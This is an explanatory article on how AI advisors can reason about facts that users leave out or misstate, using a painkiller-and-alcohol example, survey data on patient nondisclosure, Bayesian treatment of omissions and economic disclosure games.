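# How AI advisors should reason about facts a user may be withholding

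## What is the problem with advice based on an incomplete account?

An advisor who cannot examine the person asking, or look through their papers, has to rely on what that person says. Doctors, lawyers, tax preparers and insurers have always had this difficulty. AI assistants such as ChatGPT now have it too, often more severely, because the user may type only a sentence or two. These assistants run on language models, which are programs that developers train on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and then train further to answer questions and follow instructions. A model trained this way can reproduce a great deal of medicine or law, but its only information about the user is what the user has typed.

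Here, a hidden fact is one that would change the advice but that nobody has told the advisor. Nondisclosure is any failure to tell the advisor a relevant fact. Neither term implies anything about why the advisor wasn't told.

### Right for the account, wrong for the person

Most advice applies only under certain conditions. When the person asking doesn't mention one of them, the advisor has to make an assumption, and usually assumes the ordinary case. For a medical question, that is a healthy adult who takes no other medicines and has had no recent operations. The assumption is right for most people, and the advice serves them well, but it can harm the others even if every sentence in it is true.

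ChatGPT recommended heavy compound exercises to a user in India who wanted to tone their muscles. The advice was ordinary, but this user had a history of surgery on the small intestine, and heavy lifting risked a severe hernia at the scar. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), in *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, found the case among 15,555 health conversations donated by users in four countries. In 5,657 of these, the user had revealed something relevant to their health in an earlier chat. The researchers had another language model score the safety of the replies twice, first from the conversation alone and then with a profile of what the user had previously revealed. Of the conversations rated safe the first time, 25.8% were rated unsafe the second time. Depending on the country, between 5.6% and 9.9% of the conversations that looked risky in isolation turned out to be low-risk for that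 user.

These figures count replies that a model, rather than a clinician, judged risky, and they don't measure injuries. They also cover only facts that users had typed somewhere, because the method can't detect any others.

In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) had earlier found much the same pattern with invented people, using the scoring scale that Roy Chowdhury and Garimella later borrowed. Professionals in health care and finance wrote profiles of clients, some comfortable and some with several troubles at once, such as debt, illness and isolation. Identical replies scored 5 out of 7 for safety when the judge had no profile, and 3 when it had the profile of a highly vulnerable client. When the researchers added up to five facts about the client to the question, the gap narrowed for the most vulnerable clients, but about a point remained. A few extra details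 in the opening message therefore help, but don't seem to be enough.

Benchmarks, the fixed sets of questions with agreed answers that researchers use to score and compare models, tend to miss this problem. A medical exam question supplies the facts that its answer depends on, but people supply fewer. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 people in the UK written medical scenarios and had most of them consult a language model about what was wrong. When the models were given the full scenario directly, they named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time, but people using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases. In several comparisons, a model scored above 80% on corresponding exam questions while the people using it scored below 20% on the scenarios.

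Incomplete accounts explain only part of that drop. The models still mentioned a relevant condition in roughly 66% to 73% of the conversations, so more of the loss came afterwards, when participants failed to pick out the right suggestion. But when Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely, they found that 16 of the opening messages gave only part of the necessary information. These participants left things out even though they had the facts in writing and had little to be embarrassed about, since they were describing somebody else's imaginary illness.

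### A painkiller question

Most of the reasoning below uses one simple case. A user tells an AI assistant that they have back pain and that their doctor has approved two weeks of paracetamol (acetaminophen in the US). They ask whether the full daily dose is fine for that long. The user does not mention that they drink heavily every day.

The US Food and Drug Administration's guidance document *Organ-Specific Warnings* (2015) sets out the liver warning that acetaminophen packages must carry. Severe liver damage may occur if an adult takes more than the maximum daily amount, generally 4,000 mg, also takes other products containing acetaminophen, or has "3 or more alcoholic drinks every day while using this product". The sample label in NYC Health's *Understanding Nonprescription Medicine Labels* (2016) lists backache among the uses and sets a maximum of eight 500 mg gelcaps in 24 hours, for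 no more than 10 days unless a doctor directs otherwise.

British guidance is stricter about time and looser about drink. According to the NHS's *Paracetamol for adults*, people should not go beyond 3 days without a doctor's instruction. They can drink alcohol normally while taking the drug, but it may not suit anyone who is dependent on alcohol or binge drinks. The example uses the American threshold, so "heavy drinking" means three or more drinks every day. It includes the doctor's approval because without it two weeks would be too long for anybody, and the drinking would not decide the matter. (The doctor may not have heard about the drinking either.)

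### Four reasons for a gap

Most people who ask about paracetamol without mentioning alcohol presumably have nothing relevant to mention. When a user has left out something relevant, the advisor usually can't tell why from the message, and how the advisor should respond depends on the reason.

The user may not know the fact. Someone who tops up a large glass all evening may not realise that it comes to four drinks, and will sincerely but wrongly say no when asked about three drinks a day. This user needs a way to find out, such as counting the week's empty bottles. *Medical Knowledge Is Not All You Need* (Bali, Arakawa and colleagues, 2026) reports similar ignorance among 73 skin cancer patients who practised dressing a wound with a voice assistant's help. Of the 160 questions that needed a reply, 67 (41.9%) depended on the patient's own situation: what object they were holding, whether the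 dressing was adequate, or what they had already done. One patient asked, "Is this the tape?" The researchers later put the questions to seven language models, and the average error rate fell from 68% to 55% as they gave the models more material, up to the complete procedure and a clinical handout. A handout can't establish what a patient is holding, and in some of the remaining errors the models treated such unknowns as known.

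Other users know the fact but don't see that it matters. A drinker may not realize that wine has anything to do with taking a headache pill. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues, 2026) includes a test case in which a patient writes "throwing up feel sick maybe food poisning" and only later mentions a "sugar problem" and a skipped injection. In a patient with diabetes who has missed insulin, vomiting may signal diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. A patient like this has no reason to hold back, so a plain question should be enough, but the advisor has to think to ask it. In six runs, another language model played the patient, answering questions but volunteering little. The diabetes came up in only one run before a scripted line revealed it.

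*Alignment Has a Fantasia Problem* (Jo, De Simone and colleagues, 2026) reviews behavioural research on why people give AI systems so little information. People want a quick answer, often haven't worked out what they need, and assume that such a fluent assistant will fill in the rest. They may still know what is relevant. Kempermann and colleagues asked users to rank what they would mention in a health question, and professionals to rank what mattered for safe advice. The two top-five lists shared 4.5 items on average. However, the lists drew on 14 broad headings, and users were predicting what they would mention. Someone who knows that their health is relevant in general may not think to mention last night's injection.

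Other users leave the fact out on purpose, to get a particular answer or avoid a consequence, which is known as strategic omission. The drinker expects a lecture, or wants permission to take the tablets and suspects that the advisor would refuse it if told the truth. If the advisor asks bluntly, this user may deny drinking, which leaves the advisor worse off than if the user had said nothing. The advisor needs to give the user some reason to be candid, or give advice that is safe even if the user never discloses the fact. Shame isn't always the motive. One participant in the study by Bean and colleagues apparently held information back to test the model's suggestions against it. Surveys, covered in the next section, give a better idea of how common strategic omission is.

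Finally, the user may misstate the fact, knowingly or by mistake. A false statement such as "I have a couple of drinks at weekends" leaves no visible gap, so an advisor who looks only for missing information will not catch it. The advisor can compare the statement with the rest of the account and make plain which statement the advice depends on, so that a user who got it wrong has a chance to notice. Chatbots have often failed at this. *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (2025) describes replies that accepted patients' assumptions as correct. In another of the cases by Hua and colleagues, the patient opened with "leg sore maybe pulled it", and all three models offered care for a strained muscle before asking anything that might reveal a blood clot. That patient was only guessing, and an advisor who responds to every doubtful statement with suspicion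 will insult many honest people.

Sometimes nobody can establish afterwards whether the user's account was incomplete or the reply was just bad. In 2025 doctors described a 60-year-old man who consulted ChatGPT about cutting out table salt, replaced it with sodium bromide for three months, and poisoned himself. ChatGPT's suggestion of bromide probably concerned other uses, such as cleaning, according to FOX 10 Phoenix's *ChatGPT dietary advice sends man to hospital with dangerous chemical poisoning*. The doctors could not verify the exchange, as BOOM's *Study Links ChatGPT Diet Advice To Rare Case Of Bromide Toxicity* notes, so it is unclear whether the man mentioned that he meant to eat it.

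### Probabilities and costs

To compare ways of handling the painkiller question, it helps to put numbers on it. The numbers below are invented for illustration and are not estimates of anything. Suppose that 10% of the people who ask this question drink heavily, and that the possible outcomes have these costs:

| | User drinks heavily (10%) | User does not (90%) |
|---|---|---|
| Advice to take the full dose | 100 | 0 |
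| Cautious advice | 0 | 5 |

The units are arbitrary. The 100 combines the likelihood and severity of liver damage, since the official warning is only that damage may occur. The 5 represents the harm from needless caution, which might be two weeks of poorly treated back pain or a switch to an anti-inflammatory painkiller, a type of drug with its own warning about stomach bleeding.

The 10% is a prior probability, meaning the probability of the hidden fact before the advisor takes account of anything particular to this user. The probability after taking account of it is the posterior. Bayes' rule is the arithmetic that leads from one to the other, and it is easiest to follow in odds:

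posterior odds = prior odds × (how often the evidence appears when the fact is true ÷ how often it appears when the fact is false)

Suppose, in the vomiting example, that 4 in 100 people who write in about vomiting have uncontrolled diabetes, and that they mention thirst three times as often as the others do. These numbers are also made up. The prior odds of uncontrolled diabetes are 4 to 96. A mention of thirst triples them to 12 to 96, so the posterior probability is 12 in 108, or about 11%. If both groups mentioned thirst equally often, a mention would not change the odds. Silence can also be evidence, if people to whom a fact applies and people to whom it doesn't differ in how often they stay silent.

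The best advice depends on how bad each possible outcome would be as well as how likely it is. The expected loss of a piece of advice is the sum of the losses from each possible outcome, each multiplied by its probability. For example, a one-in-four chance of losing 80, with no loss otherwise, is an expected loss of 20. By this standard, the best advice has the lowest expected loss, which may not be the advice that suits the most likely type of user.

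An advisor is calibrated when its stated confidence matches how often it is right. If it says it is "90% sure" of a hundred statements, about ninety of them should be true. Calibration alone has limited value. If 10% of askers drink heavily, an advisor who told every asker "there is a 10% chance that you drink heavily" would be perfectly calibrated but would have learned nothing about any of them.

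### What the advisor can do

An advisor has four basic options, which it can combine. It can infer from the message and the prior how likely the drinking is, and advise on that basis. It can ask the user about the drinking. It can answer with conditions, giving one recommendation for people who have three or more drinks a day and another for everyone else. Or it can decline to reach a conclusion, explaining which fact is missing and why the answer depends on it.

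By default, language models have mostly answered questions by relying on an assumption they don't state. *Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) tested ten models on factual questions, more than half of them ambiguous. Most of the models could often identify the ambiguous questions when asked to. But when simply given the questions, they typically answered more than 95% of the time, almost never refused, and sought clarification in about 5% of cases at best. Those were older models, and the questions resembled trivia. The newer models that Hua and colleagues tested on medical complaints in July 2026 did ask questions, and 8 of 12 first replies contained at least three that were relevant to urgency. However, 9 of the 12 also gave advice on home care before the patient had answered anything. The test used only four scripted patients, so it can't establish how often this happens, but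 it does show how a reply can contain the right question and still leave a patient who stops reading early with the wrong advice.

Declining to answer is the safe choice for some questions, but as a general policy it would have left patients practising wound care without a useful reply to up to 67 of their 160 questions. Bali and colleagues point out that an assistant that cannot see the tape has good reason not to identify it, but the patient still needs help working out which item is the tape.

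## How often do people withhold facts from advisors, and why?

The simplest way to find out how often people withhold facts from an advisor is to ask them later, without the advisor present. *Prevalence of and Factors Associated With Patient Nondisclosure of Medically Relevant Information* (Levy, Scherer and colleagues, 2018) reports two online surveys that did this with a total of 4,510 American adults. One sample came from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace where people do small paid tasks, and had an average age of 36. The other came from a commercial survey panel and included only people aged 50 or over. Both surveys asked whether respondents had "ever avoided telling a health care provider" each of seven things. In the younger sample, 81.1% said they had avoided telling a provider at least one of them, compared with 61.4% in the older sample.

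| What the patient had ever avoided telling | Younger sample (2,011 people) | Older sample (2,499 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreed with the recommendation | 45.7% | 31.4% |
| Did not understand the instructions | 31.8% | 24.3% |
| Had an unhealthy diet | 24.5% | 20.3% |
| Did not take a prescription as instructed | 22.5% | 17.6% |
| Did not exercise | 22.2% | 21.6% |
| Took a certain medication | 15.5% | 10.4% |
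| Took someone else's prescription medication | 13.9% | 8.8% |

The two overall figures include disagreement and confusion, the most common items, which arise only after a doctor has given advice. Most of what a doctor would want to know beforehand was withheld less often, at rates from 8.8% to 24.5%. But those percentages are shares of all respondents, including people with nothing to withhold, such as those who had never taken another person's pills. Among people who had taken them, the share who kept quiet must be higher than the table suggests, though we can't tell from the survey how much higher.

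The wording also covers both staying silent and lying. A patient who never brings up their diet and a patient who lies when the doctor asks about it could both say they avoided telling. A direct question might be enough to get the truth from the first patient, but it has already failed with the second.

### Motives

Respondents who had withheld something could pick several reasons from a list. The most common was not wanting to be judged or lectured, which they chose 81.8% of the time in the younger sample and 64.1% in the older. The next most common were not wanting to hear how harmful the behaviour was (75.7% and 61.1%) and embarrassment (60.9% and 49.9%). Many hadn't wanted to seem a difficult patient (50.8% and 38.1%) or to take up more of the doctor's time (45.2% and 35.9%). Some hadn't thought the fact mattered (38.6% and 32.9%). About a third of the time, people had wanted to keep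 the information out of their medical record, or to avoid a difficult change that the doctor would recommend. Fear that the doctor would tell their family was much rarer, at about 13%.

However, the researchers left the option about judgement off the list of reasons for hiding disagreement or confusion, the two most common kinds of withholding. The 81.8% therefore covers only people who hid other things, such as a poor diet. Levy and colleagues also warn that respondents may have worked out their reasons afterwards.

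People also often withhold facts because no one asks. Levy and colleagues cite a review of studies in which 20% to 77% of cancer patients hadn't told their clinicians about using complementary or alternative medicine. Common reasons included the clinician never asking, the patient expecting disapproval, and the patient thinking it had no bearing on their main treatment.

Some of these motives probably don't apply to AI assistants. Few users are likely to worry about taking up a chatbot's time. But a chatbot can lecture as readily as a doctor, and a user who has been lectured about drinking may well not mention it next time.

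### Who withholds more

Sicker people were slightly more likely to have withheld something. Each step down a five-point scale from excellent to poor health was associated with about 15% higher odds in the younger sample and 25% in the older. Having a chronic illness was associated with 40% higher odds in the younger sample, but there was no significant difference in the older one. Levy and colleagues worry that the patients who most need good care are more likely to undermine it. The pattern may be partly because people in poor health see more doctors and so have more chances to withhold something at least once.

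If so, the age difference is puzzling. Older people have had more appointments, so more of them should have withheld something at some point, yet fewer said they had. They may have been more candid with their doctors, they may have forgotten, or they may be less willing to admit it in a survey. The researchers expect that respondents who weren't frank understated their withholding, which would make the true rates higher.

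### Abuse, suicidal thoughts and other threats

The same surveys also asked about depression, suicidal thoughts, abuse and sexual assault, and *Assessment of Patient Nondisclosures to Clinicians of Experiencing Imminent Threats* (Levy, Scherer and colleagues, 2019) reports the answers. These percentages include only people who had experienced the threat in question, which makes them more useful to an advisor than the earlier figures. Of those who had experienced at least one of the four, 47.5% in the younger sample and 40.0% in the older had at some time kept one or more from a clinician. In both samples, the rate was about 42% for abuse and about 37% for suicidal thoughts. The samples differed more on depression (38.1% of the younger and 29.0% of the older) and sexual assault (28.8% and 41.6%).

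Embarrassment was the most common reason here, at just over 70% in both samples. People also cited consequences more often than they did for diet and exercise. More than half the time, they hadn't wanted the information in their medical record or hadn't wanted to face what might follow, such as antidepressants or therapy. Reassuring people that nobody will judge them may do little to ease worries about consequences.

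These surveys don't cover lawyers' clients, and the medical rates are a poor guide to how often those clients withhold facts. A client may have far more to lose from an admission than a patient admitting to a lack of exercise, but legal privilege keeps what clients tell their lawyers confidential.

### Are people franker with machines?

If fear of judgement is such a common motive, people should be more open with a machine, and several older experiments found that they were. Schober, Conrad and colleagues (2015), in *Precision and Disclosure in Text and Voice Interviews on Smartphones*, randomly assigned 634 iPhone users to answer 32 survey questions by voice or text, from either a human interviewer or an automated system. Fifteen of the questions had potentially embarrassing answers. Respondents gave more of the most embarrassing answers to the automated systems than to the human interviewers,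 with a clear difference on how often they drank. They also gave more of these answers by text than by voice. For example, 25.4% admitted by text to exercising less than once a week, compared with 12.9% by voice. The two effects were independent, which is encouraging for typed conversations with a machine. But respondents were answering direct questions, those who texted replied with single characters, and little depended on what they said.

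In *It's Only a Computer*, Gratch, Lucas and colleagues had participants talk about their mental health with an animated figure on a screen. The researchers told some participants that a computer was running the figure and others that a person in the next room was controlling it. Those who believed a computer was running it reported less fear of a negative evaluation and less effort to make a good impression. Whether a person was really in control made no difference to either. One participant explained, "A human being would be judgmental." The experiment measured how participants felt, not how many facts they disclosed, and the final analysis left out anyone who hadn't believed what the researchers told them.

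Lucas, Rizzo and colleagues (2017) counted the symptoms that service members disclosed in *Reporting Mental Health Symptoms*. Their first study followed 24 members of the Colorado National Guard who had just returned from a year in Afghanistan. Out of three core symptoms of post-traumatic stress disorder, they reported an average of 0.25 on the official form, which goes into their military health record, 0.33 on an anonymous version and 0.79 to a virtual interviewer. However, the interviewer's questions were worded differently from those on the forms. When the researchers used identical wording with 126 serving and former members of the military, the averages were closer, at 1.21 to the interviewer and 1.05 on the anonymous form, and the difference was just short of statistical significance. In both studies everyone completed the anonymous form first, so some may have remembered more by the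 interview. Neither study included a human interviewer for comparison.

### What people tell chatbots

Newer studies of current chatbots lean the other way. Wilfried Kunde, Moritz Reis and colleagues had 500 people write reports of an unusual headache or flu-like symptoms, according to the University of Würzburg. Participants believed that either an AI chatbot or a human doctor would read them. Medical Dialogues' *Incomplete Symptom Reporting to AI May Affect Health Assessments, Study Suggests* gives average lengths of about 255 characters for doctors and 228 for the AI, a difference of roughly a tenth, or a few words. There is little to be ashamed of in a headache, so the study could not show any advantage machines may have with embarrassing facts.

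In *Can Medical Chatbots Trigger Disinhibition and Encourage Health Information Disclosure?*, Alsaad, Alanezi and colleagues (2026) asked 373 people to imagine a mental health consultation that ended with the question "Do you ever see or hear things that others don't?" Average willingness to disclose was 4.78 for a face-to-face meeting, 4.23 for a doctor on a chat screen and 3.85 for a chatbot. According to the paper's summary, people were less willing to disclose to chatbots than to humans, but the difference between the chatbot and the doctor on the chat screen was not statistically significant. The comparison was also weaker than the researchers intended because participants who saw the doctor on the chat screen tended to agree that they had been talking to a machine (an average of 5.12 out of 7).

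People may answer a machine's questions more frankly than a person's but volunteer less information to it. That would reconcile the iPhone experiment with the symptom reports, but it fits poorly with Alsaad and colleagues' results, because their scenario ended in a direct question. However, their participants only imagined the conversation, and none of these studies compared volunteering with answering.

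Anonymity probably matters as well. In the survey behind *Chatbot-assisted self-assessment (CASA)*, participants were more comfortable giving chatbots sensitive health information than identifying details. People may be less open with a machine that already knows their name.

Patients may not tell their doctors that they used a chatbot. *Generative AI use before medical visits*, a Polish survey that recruited through social media, included 519 people who had used AI before a medical visit. When asked whether they disclosed this, 82.5% said no. The survey didn't confirm that the visits took place, so some of these people may not have seen a doctor.

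### Leaving things out without meaning to

Many users who leave out a relevant fact aren't hiding it. *What's Up, Doc?* (2025), a study of real health conversations with chatbots, describes people who ask for a diagnosis or treatment first and reveal their medical history later. One user asked how to lower a lab test result, and only afterwards mentioned that a clinician had said the cause was genetic and nothing could be done. In *Metacognitive Demands and Strategies While Using Off-The-Shelf AI Conversational Agents* (2026), 6 of 15 participants worried that they might leave out something important when they led with their most serious symptoms. One asked, "what if I miss something important and that shifts the entire response".

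A trial by Bean and colleagues, in which people took written medical scenarios to a chatbot, gives a rough idea of how much missing context matters. *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025) notes that participants with a chatbot were no better at identifying conditions than people without one, and attributes this to users' difficulty in providing context. The trial's figures suggest that this difficulty explains at most half of the failure. Participants using the models named a relevant condition about 60 percentage points less often than the models did when given the full scenarios, but only about 22 to 29 of those points were lost because the model never named one during the conversation.

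Even that part isn't all due to missing facts. Gavi's *Why AI health chatbots won't make you better at diagnosing yourself* reports that the chatbot sometimes misinterpreted key details. Given a complete account, models working alone recommended the right course of action, such as calling a doctor or going to urgent care, only a little over 56% of the time, according to Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots*.

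Kempermann and colleagues had 100 regular chatbot users per topic rank what they would mention. For all four financial topics, users put income, debt and savings in the top three places, as professionals did. For questions about substance use and other risky habits, users put their health first, while professionals put family situation first and health fifth. The ten professionals also barely agreed with one another on these questions, scoring 0.15 on a scale where 1 is complete agreement, compared with 0.84 for debt. Users can hardly know what to include in a question about drinking if professionals can't agree on what matters.

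These rankings can't show how often people would disclose anything, because even someone who would type only the bare question had to put the 14 headings in order. It is also easier to say that one would mention "health status" than to disclose a recent recovery from anorexia, as one of the study's invented clients would have needed to do when asking about weight loss.

### Using the rates as priors

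The 81.1% figure measures how many people have ever withheld something, so it shouldn't be treated as the probability that a particular user is hiding something. Suppose a patient withholds something at one appointment in twenty, at random. After 32 appointments, the chance that they have done so at least once is about 81%. If they have, they would give the same answer to an "ever" question as a patient who withholds something every time.

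To set a prior on a hidden fact, an advisor needs to know how common that fact is among people who ask the same question. Surveys about withholding don't measure this, so the advisor has to use other sources, such as health statistics for similar people. The advisor also needs to know how often people leave the fact out when it applies to them. The 2019 figures on abuse and suicidal thoughts come closest to measuring this, because they exclude people with nothing to report. But they too cover a lifetime, so someone who hid abuse from one doctor and told the next still counts as having withheld it.

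The rankings are more dependable than the rates. The two samples differed by almost 20 percentage points on whether people had withheld anything, but the top five reasons were the same and in the same order, and the kinds of information ranked nearly the same. An assistant can reasonably expect people to be more reluctant to disclose things they might be lectured about, but it can't tell how many will withhold them. It also has no reliable way to adjust a rate from the doctor's office for a chat window. The iPhone experiment suggests that people will be franker with it about drinking, but the symptom reports suggest that they will tell it a little less about everything else.

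## What should an advisor infer from what a user does not say?

Suppose a user writes that they are 45, have back pain and take no other medicines. The message doesn't mention alcohol, and that omission may be informative. Whether it is depends on the reporting process, meaning the rule or habit that determines which facts a person mentions, given what is true. Bayes' rule can account for this without modification if the advisor treats the whole message, including what it omits, as the evidence. The advisor then needs to estimate how often heavy drinkers would send such a message and how often other people would.

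### Three prisoners

An advisor can reach a wrong answer from true statements if it ignores how the speaker chose what to say. Grünwald and Halpern show this in *Updating Probabilities* with an old puzzle. The authorities will spare one of three prisoners, a, b and c, and execute the other two. Each has a one-in-three chance of surviving. Prisoner a asks the jailer, who knows the outcome, to name one of the other two who will die, and the jailer truthfully says "b". Prisoner a concludes that his chance has risen to one in two, since only he and c remain. But the jailer had to name either b or c, and prisoner a would have drawn the same conclusion from either answer, so asking can't have made him safer.

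To get the right answer, a has to consider what the jailer would have said in each case. If c is the survivor, the jailer has to say "b", and if b is the survivor, he has to say "c". Only when a survives does the jailer have a choice, and the meaning of "b" depends on how he makes it. Suppose the whole thing happens 600 times, and each prisoner survives 200 times:

| Jailer's habit when a survives | Says "b" when c survives | Says "b" when a survives | a's chance after hearing "b" |
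|---|---|---|---|
| Tosses a coin | 200 | 100 | 1 in 3 |
| Always says "b" | 200 | 200 | 1 in 2 |
| Never says "b" | 200 | 0 | 0 |

The jailer says the same thing in every row. The answer of one in two is right only if he says "b" whenever he can, and if that jailer said "c", a would be certain to die.

The better-known Monty Hall puzzle, in which a game-show host opens a door that he knows has a goat behind it, has the same structure. Language models have seen it many times in training, but that doesn't mean they can reason about reporting processes. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) describes a test with an altered version in which the correct answer was to keep the original door. Several models still gave the usual answer, which is to switch. The test used a single puzzle, so it is weak evidence of how often models make this kind of mistake.

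### When an advisor can ignore silence

Working out everything a speaker might have said is laborious, and sometimes it makes no difference. Grünwald and Halpern set out the condition for this. The speaker must be equally likely to give the report in every situation that the report leaves open:

P(report | one situation) = P(report | any other situation that fits the report)

The coin-tossing jailer fails this test, because he always says "b" when c survives but only half the time when a survives.

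A user who never mentions alcohol leaves the advisor with a missing value. One who writes "I drink socially" gives a vague one, which might mean anything from a glass a month to several a night. The advisor can ignore the vagueness only if people at all of those levels are equally likely to use the phrase. Statisticians call this condition "coarsening at random". Heitjan and Rubin introduced it in 1991, extending the "missing at random" condition that Rubin studied in 1976 for values that are missing entirely.

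The name "at random" is slightly misleading, because people can have good reasons for leaving a fact out, as long as those reasons have nothing to do with what the fact is. For example, a user who types only two lines because their bus is coming won't mention alcohol, whether they drink or not.

The condition isn't guaranteed to hold in free conversation. Grünwald and Halpern prove that it is certain to hold only if the possible reports don't overlap, so that each situation allows just one truthful report. A form meets this requirement if everyone has to tick either "fewer than three drinks a day" or "three or more" and does so truthfully. In a chat, anyone can also say nothing, whatever their situation, so the possible reports overlap. Silence may still be uninformative there, but only because of people's habits, and someone has to know those habits to establish that it is.

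A developer can't tell from stored conversations alone, even millions of them, whether users' reporting meets the condition. Grünwald and Halpern cite a 1997 proof by Gill, van der Laan and Robins that any observed pattern of reports could have come from a reporting process that meets it. They add that in some cases this is true only if certain situations never occur. The developer would need to learn the facts users didn't report, for instance by following up with a sample of users who didn't mention alcohol. The study of donated ChatGPT conversations did something similar by looking at users' earlier chats.

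### Silence about alcohol

Suppose 1,000 people ask the earlier painkiller question, and 100 of them drink heavily. If they all send a short message about back pain and paracetamol, hardly anyone will mention alcohol unasked. Heavy drinkers leave it out about as often as everyone else, so a user who doesn't mention alcohol still has about a 10% chance of being a heavy drinker.

Now suppose that a user sends a full history instead. They give their age and weight, other medicines, past operations, how much they smoke and how they sleep, but don't mention alcohol. Suppose 90% of heavy drinkers who write such a history would leave out alcohol, compared with 30% of other people. (These percentages are invented, like the 10%.) Among 1,000 such users, 90 of the 100 heavy drinkers and 270 of the 900 others leave it out. The probability that a user who leaves it out drinks heavily is 90 in 360, or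 25%. Because the omission is three times as common among heavy drinkers, it triples the odds of heavy drinking, from 1:9 to 3:9.

An advisor who assumed that everyone who left alcohol out was a heavy drinker would still be wrong for three-quarters of these users. The probability that such a user drinks heavily depends much more on the share of other users who leave alcohol out (30%) than on the share of heavy drinkers who do (90%). If every heavy drinker left it out, the probability would rise only to 27%, but if just 5% of the others did, it would be 67%. An omission is strong evidence only when people with nothing to hide would usually have mentioned the subject, and the research on what users think is relevant suggests that many of them wouldn't.

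An advisor rarely knows how users decide what to mention. *Robust Probability Updating* (2015) proposes formal rules for such cases, but simple bounds are also useful. Suppose 10% of users drink heavily, and the advisor is confident that heavy drinkers are at least as likely as others to skip the subject and that at least 30% of the others skip it. The probability that a user who skips it drinks heavily must then be between 10% and 27%, even if the advisor knows nothing more about how heavy drinkers behave.

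Silence can also lower a probability. Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 users take a blood thinner, that 80 of those would list it in a full history, and that nobody lists medicines they don't take. Of the 920 users who don't mention a blood thinner, only 20 take one, so the probability falls from 10% to about 2%. Silence about drinking has the opposite effect because people who drink little often say so when they describe their health, whereas people who don't take a blood thinner have no reason to mention it.

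*When Absence Is Evidence* (2026) presents a test of whether language models can judge when an absence justifies a negative answer. The model must choose between "certified negative" and "unknown". Those labels suit a question such as whether a patient takes a drug that doesn't appear on a complete list of their medicines. Neither label fits a patient who gives a full history but doesn't mention alcohol, because the omission makes it more likely that they drink.

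An advisor must notice an omission before it can infer anything from it. *AbsenceBench* (2025) found that models of the time were poor at detecting what was missing from a text, and did worse when less was missing. They did much better when a placeholder marked each gap. A checklist with an empty line for alcohol might similarly help a medical advisor notice that a user hasn't mentioned drinking, although the benchmark didn't test that.

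### The unravelling argument

So far we have treated users' disclosure habits as fixed. Economists have studied speakers who instead choose what to disclose, expecting the listener to draw conclusions from silence. In 1981, Grossman and Milgrom separately argued that under certain conditions nobody can gain by keeping quiet. The usual example is a seller whose product has a grade from 1 to 5, with each grade equally likely. The seller has a certificate proving the grade and can choose whether to show it. The buyer pays whatever grade they expect, so a product with an expected grade of 3 sells for 3.

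1. If no seller shows a certificate, the buyer expects the average grade, 3. Sellers with grades 4 and 5 would do better by showing theirs.
2. Once they do, a silent seller must have grade 1, 2 or 3, and the buyer pays 2. The seller with grade 3 now does better by showing the certificate.
3. Silence then means grade 1 or 2, and the buyer pays 1.5. The seller with grade 2 shows the certificate as well.
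4. Only grade 1 is left. A sceptical buyer takes silence to mean the lowest grade, and is right.

Economists call this unravelling. If it applied to the painkiller question, people who never drink would say so, then people who have one drink a day would say so to avoid being mistaken for heavier drinkers, and so on until only the heaviest drinkers were silent. The advisor could then infer that a user who didn't mention their drinking was a heavy drinker.

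But the argument holds only if the seller knows the grade, can prove it at no cost and always wants to seem as good as possible, and if the buyer draws the right conclusion. Each of these assumptions can fail.

The speaker may not have the fact. *Covert learning and disclosure* (2023) traces this objection to Dye in 1985 and to Jung and Kwon in 1988. Suppose half of all sellers never received a certificate. Out of 100 sellers, 50 have nothing to show, and their average grade is 3. If the 20 certified sellers with grades 1 and 2 also keep quiet, the average grade of silent sellers is 180 ÷ 70, or about 2.6. Sellers with grade 3 still gain by showing it, but those with grades 1 and 2 do better by staying silent, because buyers can't distinguish them from sellers without a certificate. Similarly, some users have never counted their drinks, so users who do know their count can keep quiet without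 standing out.

Disclosure can also be costly, an objection that goes back to Jovanovic in 1982 and Verrecchia in 1983. If showing a certificate costs slightly more than one grade is worth, the seller with grade 3 nets slightly less than 2 by showing it and gets 2 by staying silent, so unravelling stops there. Someone asking about their health may be held back by embarrassment, the prospect of an entry in a medical record, or just the effort of typing another sentence.

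The lack of proof is a bigger obstacle in a chat. According to *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019), full disclosure follows if the sender can prove any true claim. But anyone can type "I hardly drink", so that sentence doesn't distinguish a light drinker from a heavy drinker who is willing to lie. A photo of a prescription or a lab result is closer to proof.

Another problem arises when the listener has only a few possible responses. *Withholding Verifiable Information* (2022) explains that speakers can withhold information when the listener can't adjust finely to small changes in belief. Suppose the buyer can only accept or refuse the product at a fixed price, and accepts if the expected grade is at least 3. If every seller stays silent, the expected grade is exactly 3, so the buyer accepts and no seller gains by showing a certificate. Painkiller advice is similar if it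 comes in two versions, the full dose or caution. A user who has one drink a week gets the same answer as one who has none, and so has no reason to mention the drink.

Finally, listeners may be too trusting. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested this with a laboratory game between a sender who had private information and a receiver who didn't. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, so unravelling was incomplete. How much they withheld was closely related to what they expected receivers to do, and their expectations were accurate on average. Many receivers weren't sceptical enough about silence unless they got repeated feedback. In the example with five grades, if buyers pay 2.5 for a silent seller's product, sellers with grades 1 and 2 gain by staying silent, and buyers overpay by 1 on average.

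### Choosing the best of several facts

A speaker can also seem forthcoming but mislead by sharing only the most flattering evidence. In *A Computational Account of Epistemic Vigilance*, Fang, Hawkins and colleagues give the example of an investigator funded by a drug company who truthfully reports that some patients improved but omits that most did not.

How much weight a reported fact deserves again depends on how the user chose it. Suppose a healthy person gets a normal blood pressure reading 90% of the time, and someone with a problem gets one 50% of the time. If a user took one reading and it was normal, the odds of good health rise by a factor of 1.8. If they took three and sent only the best, a healthy person would have at least one normal reading 99.9% of the time, and someone with a problem 87.5% of the time. The same true reading now raises the odds by a factor of only 1.14. An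 advisor that doesn't know how many readings the user took can't tell how much weight to give the one it sees.

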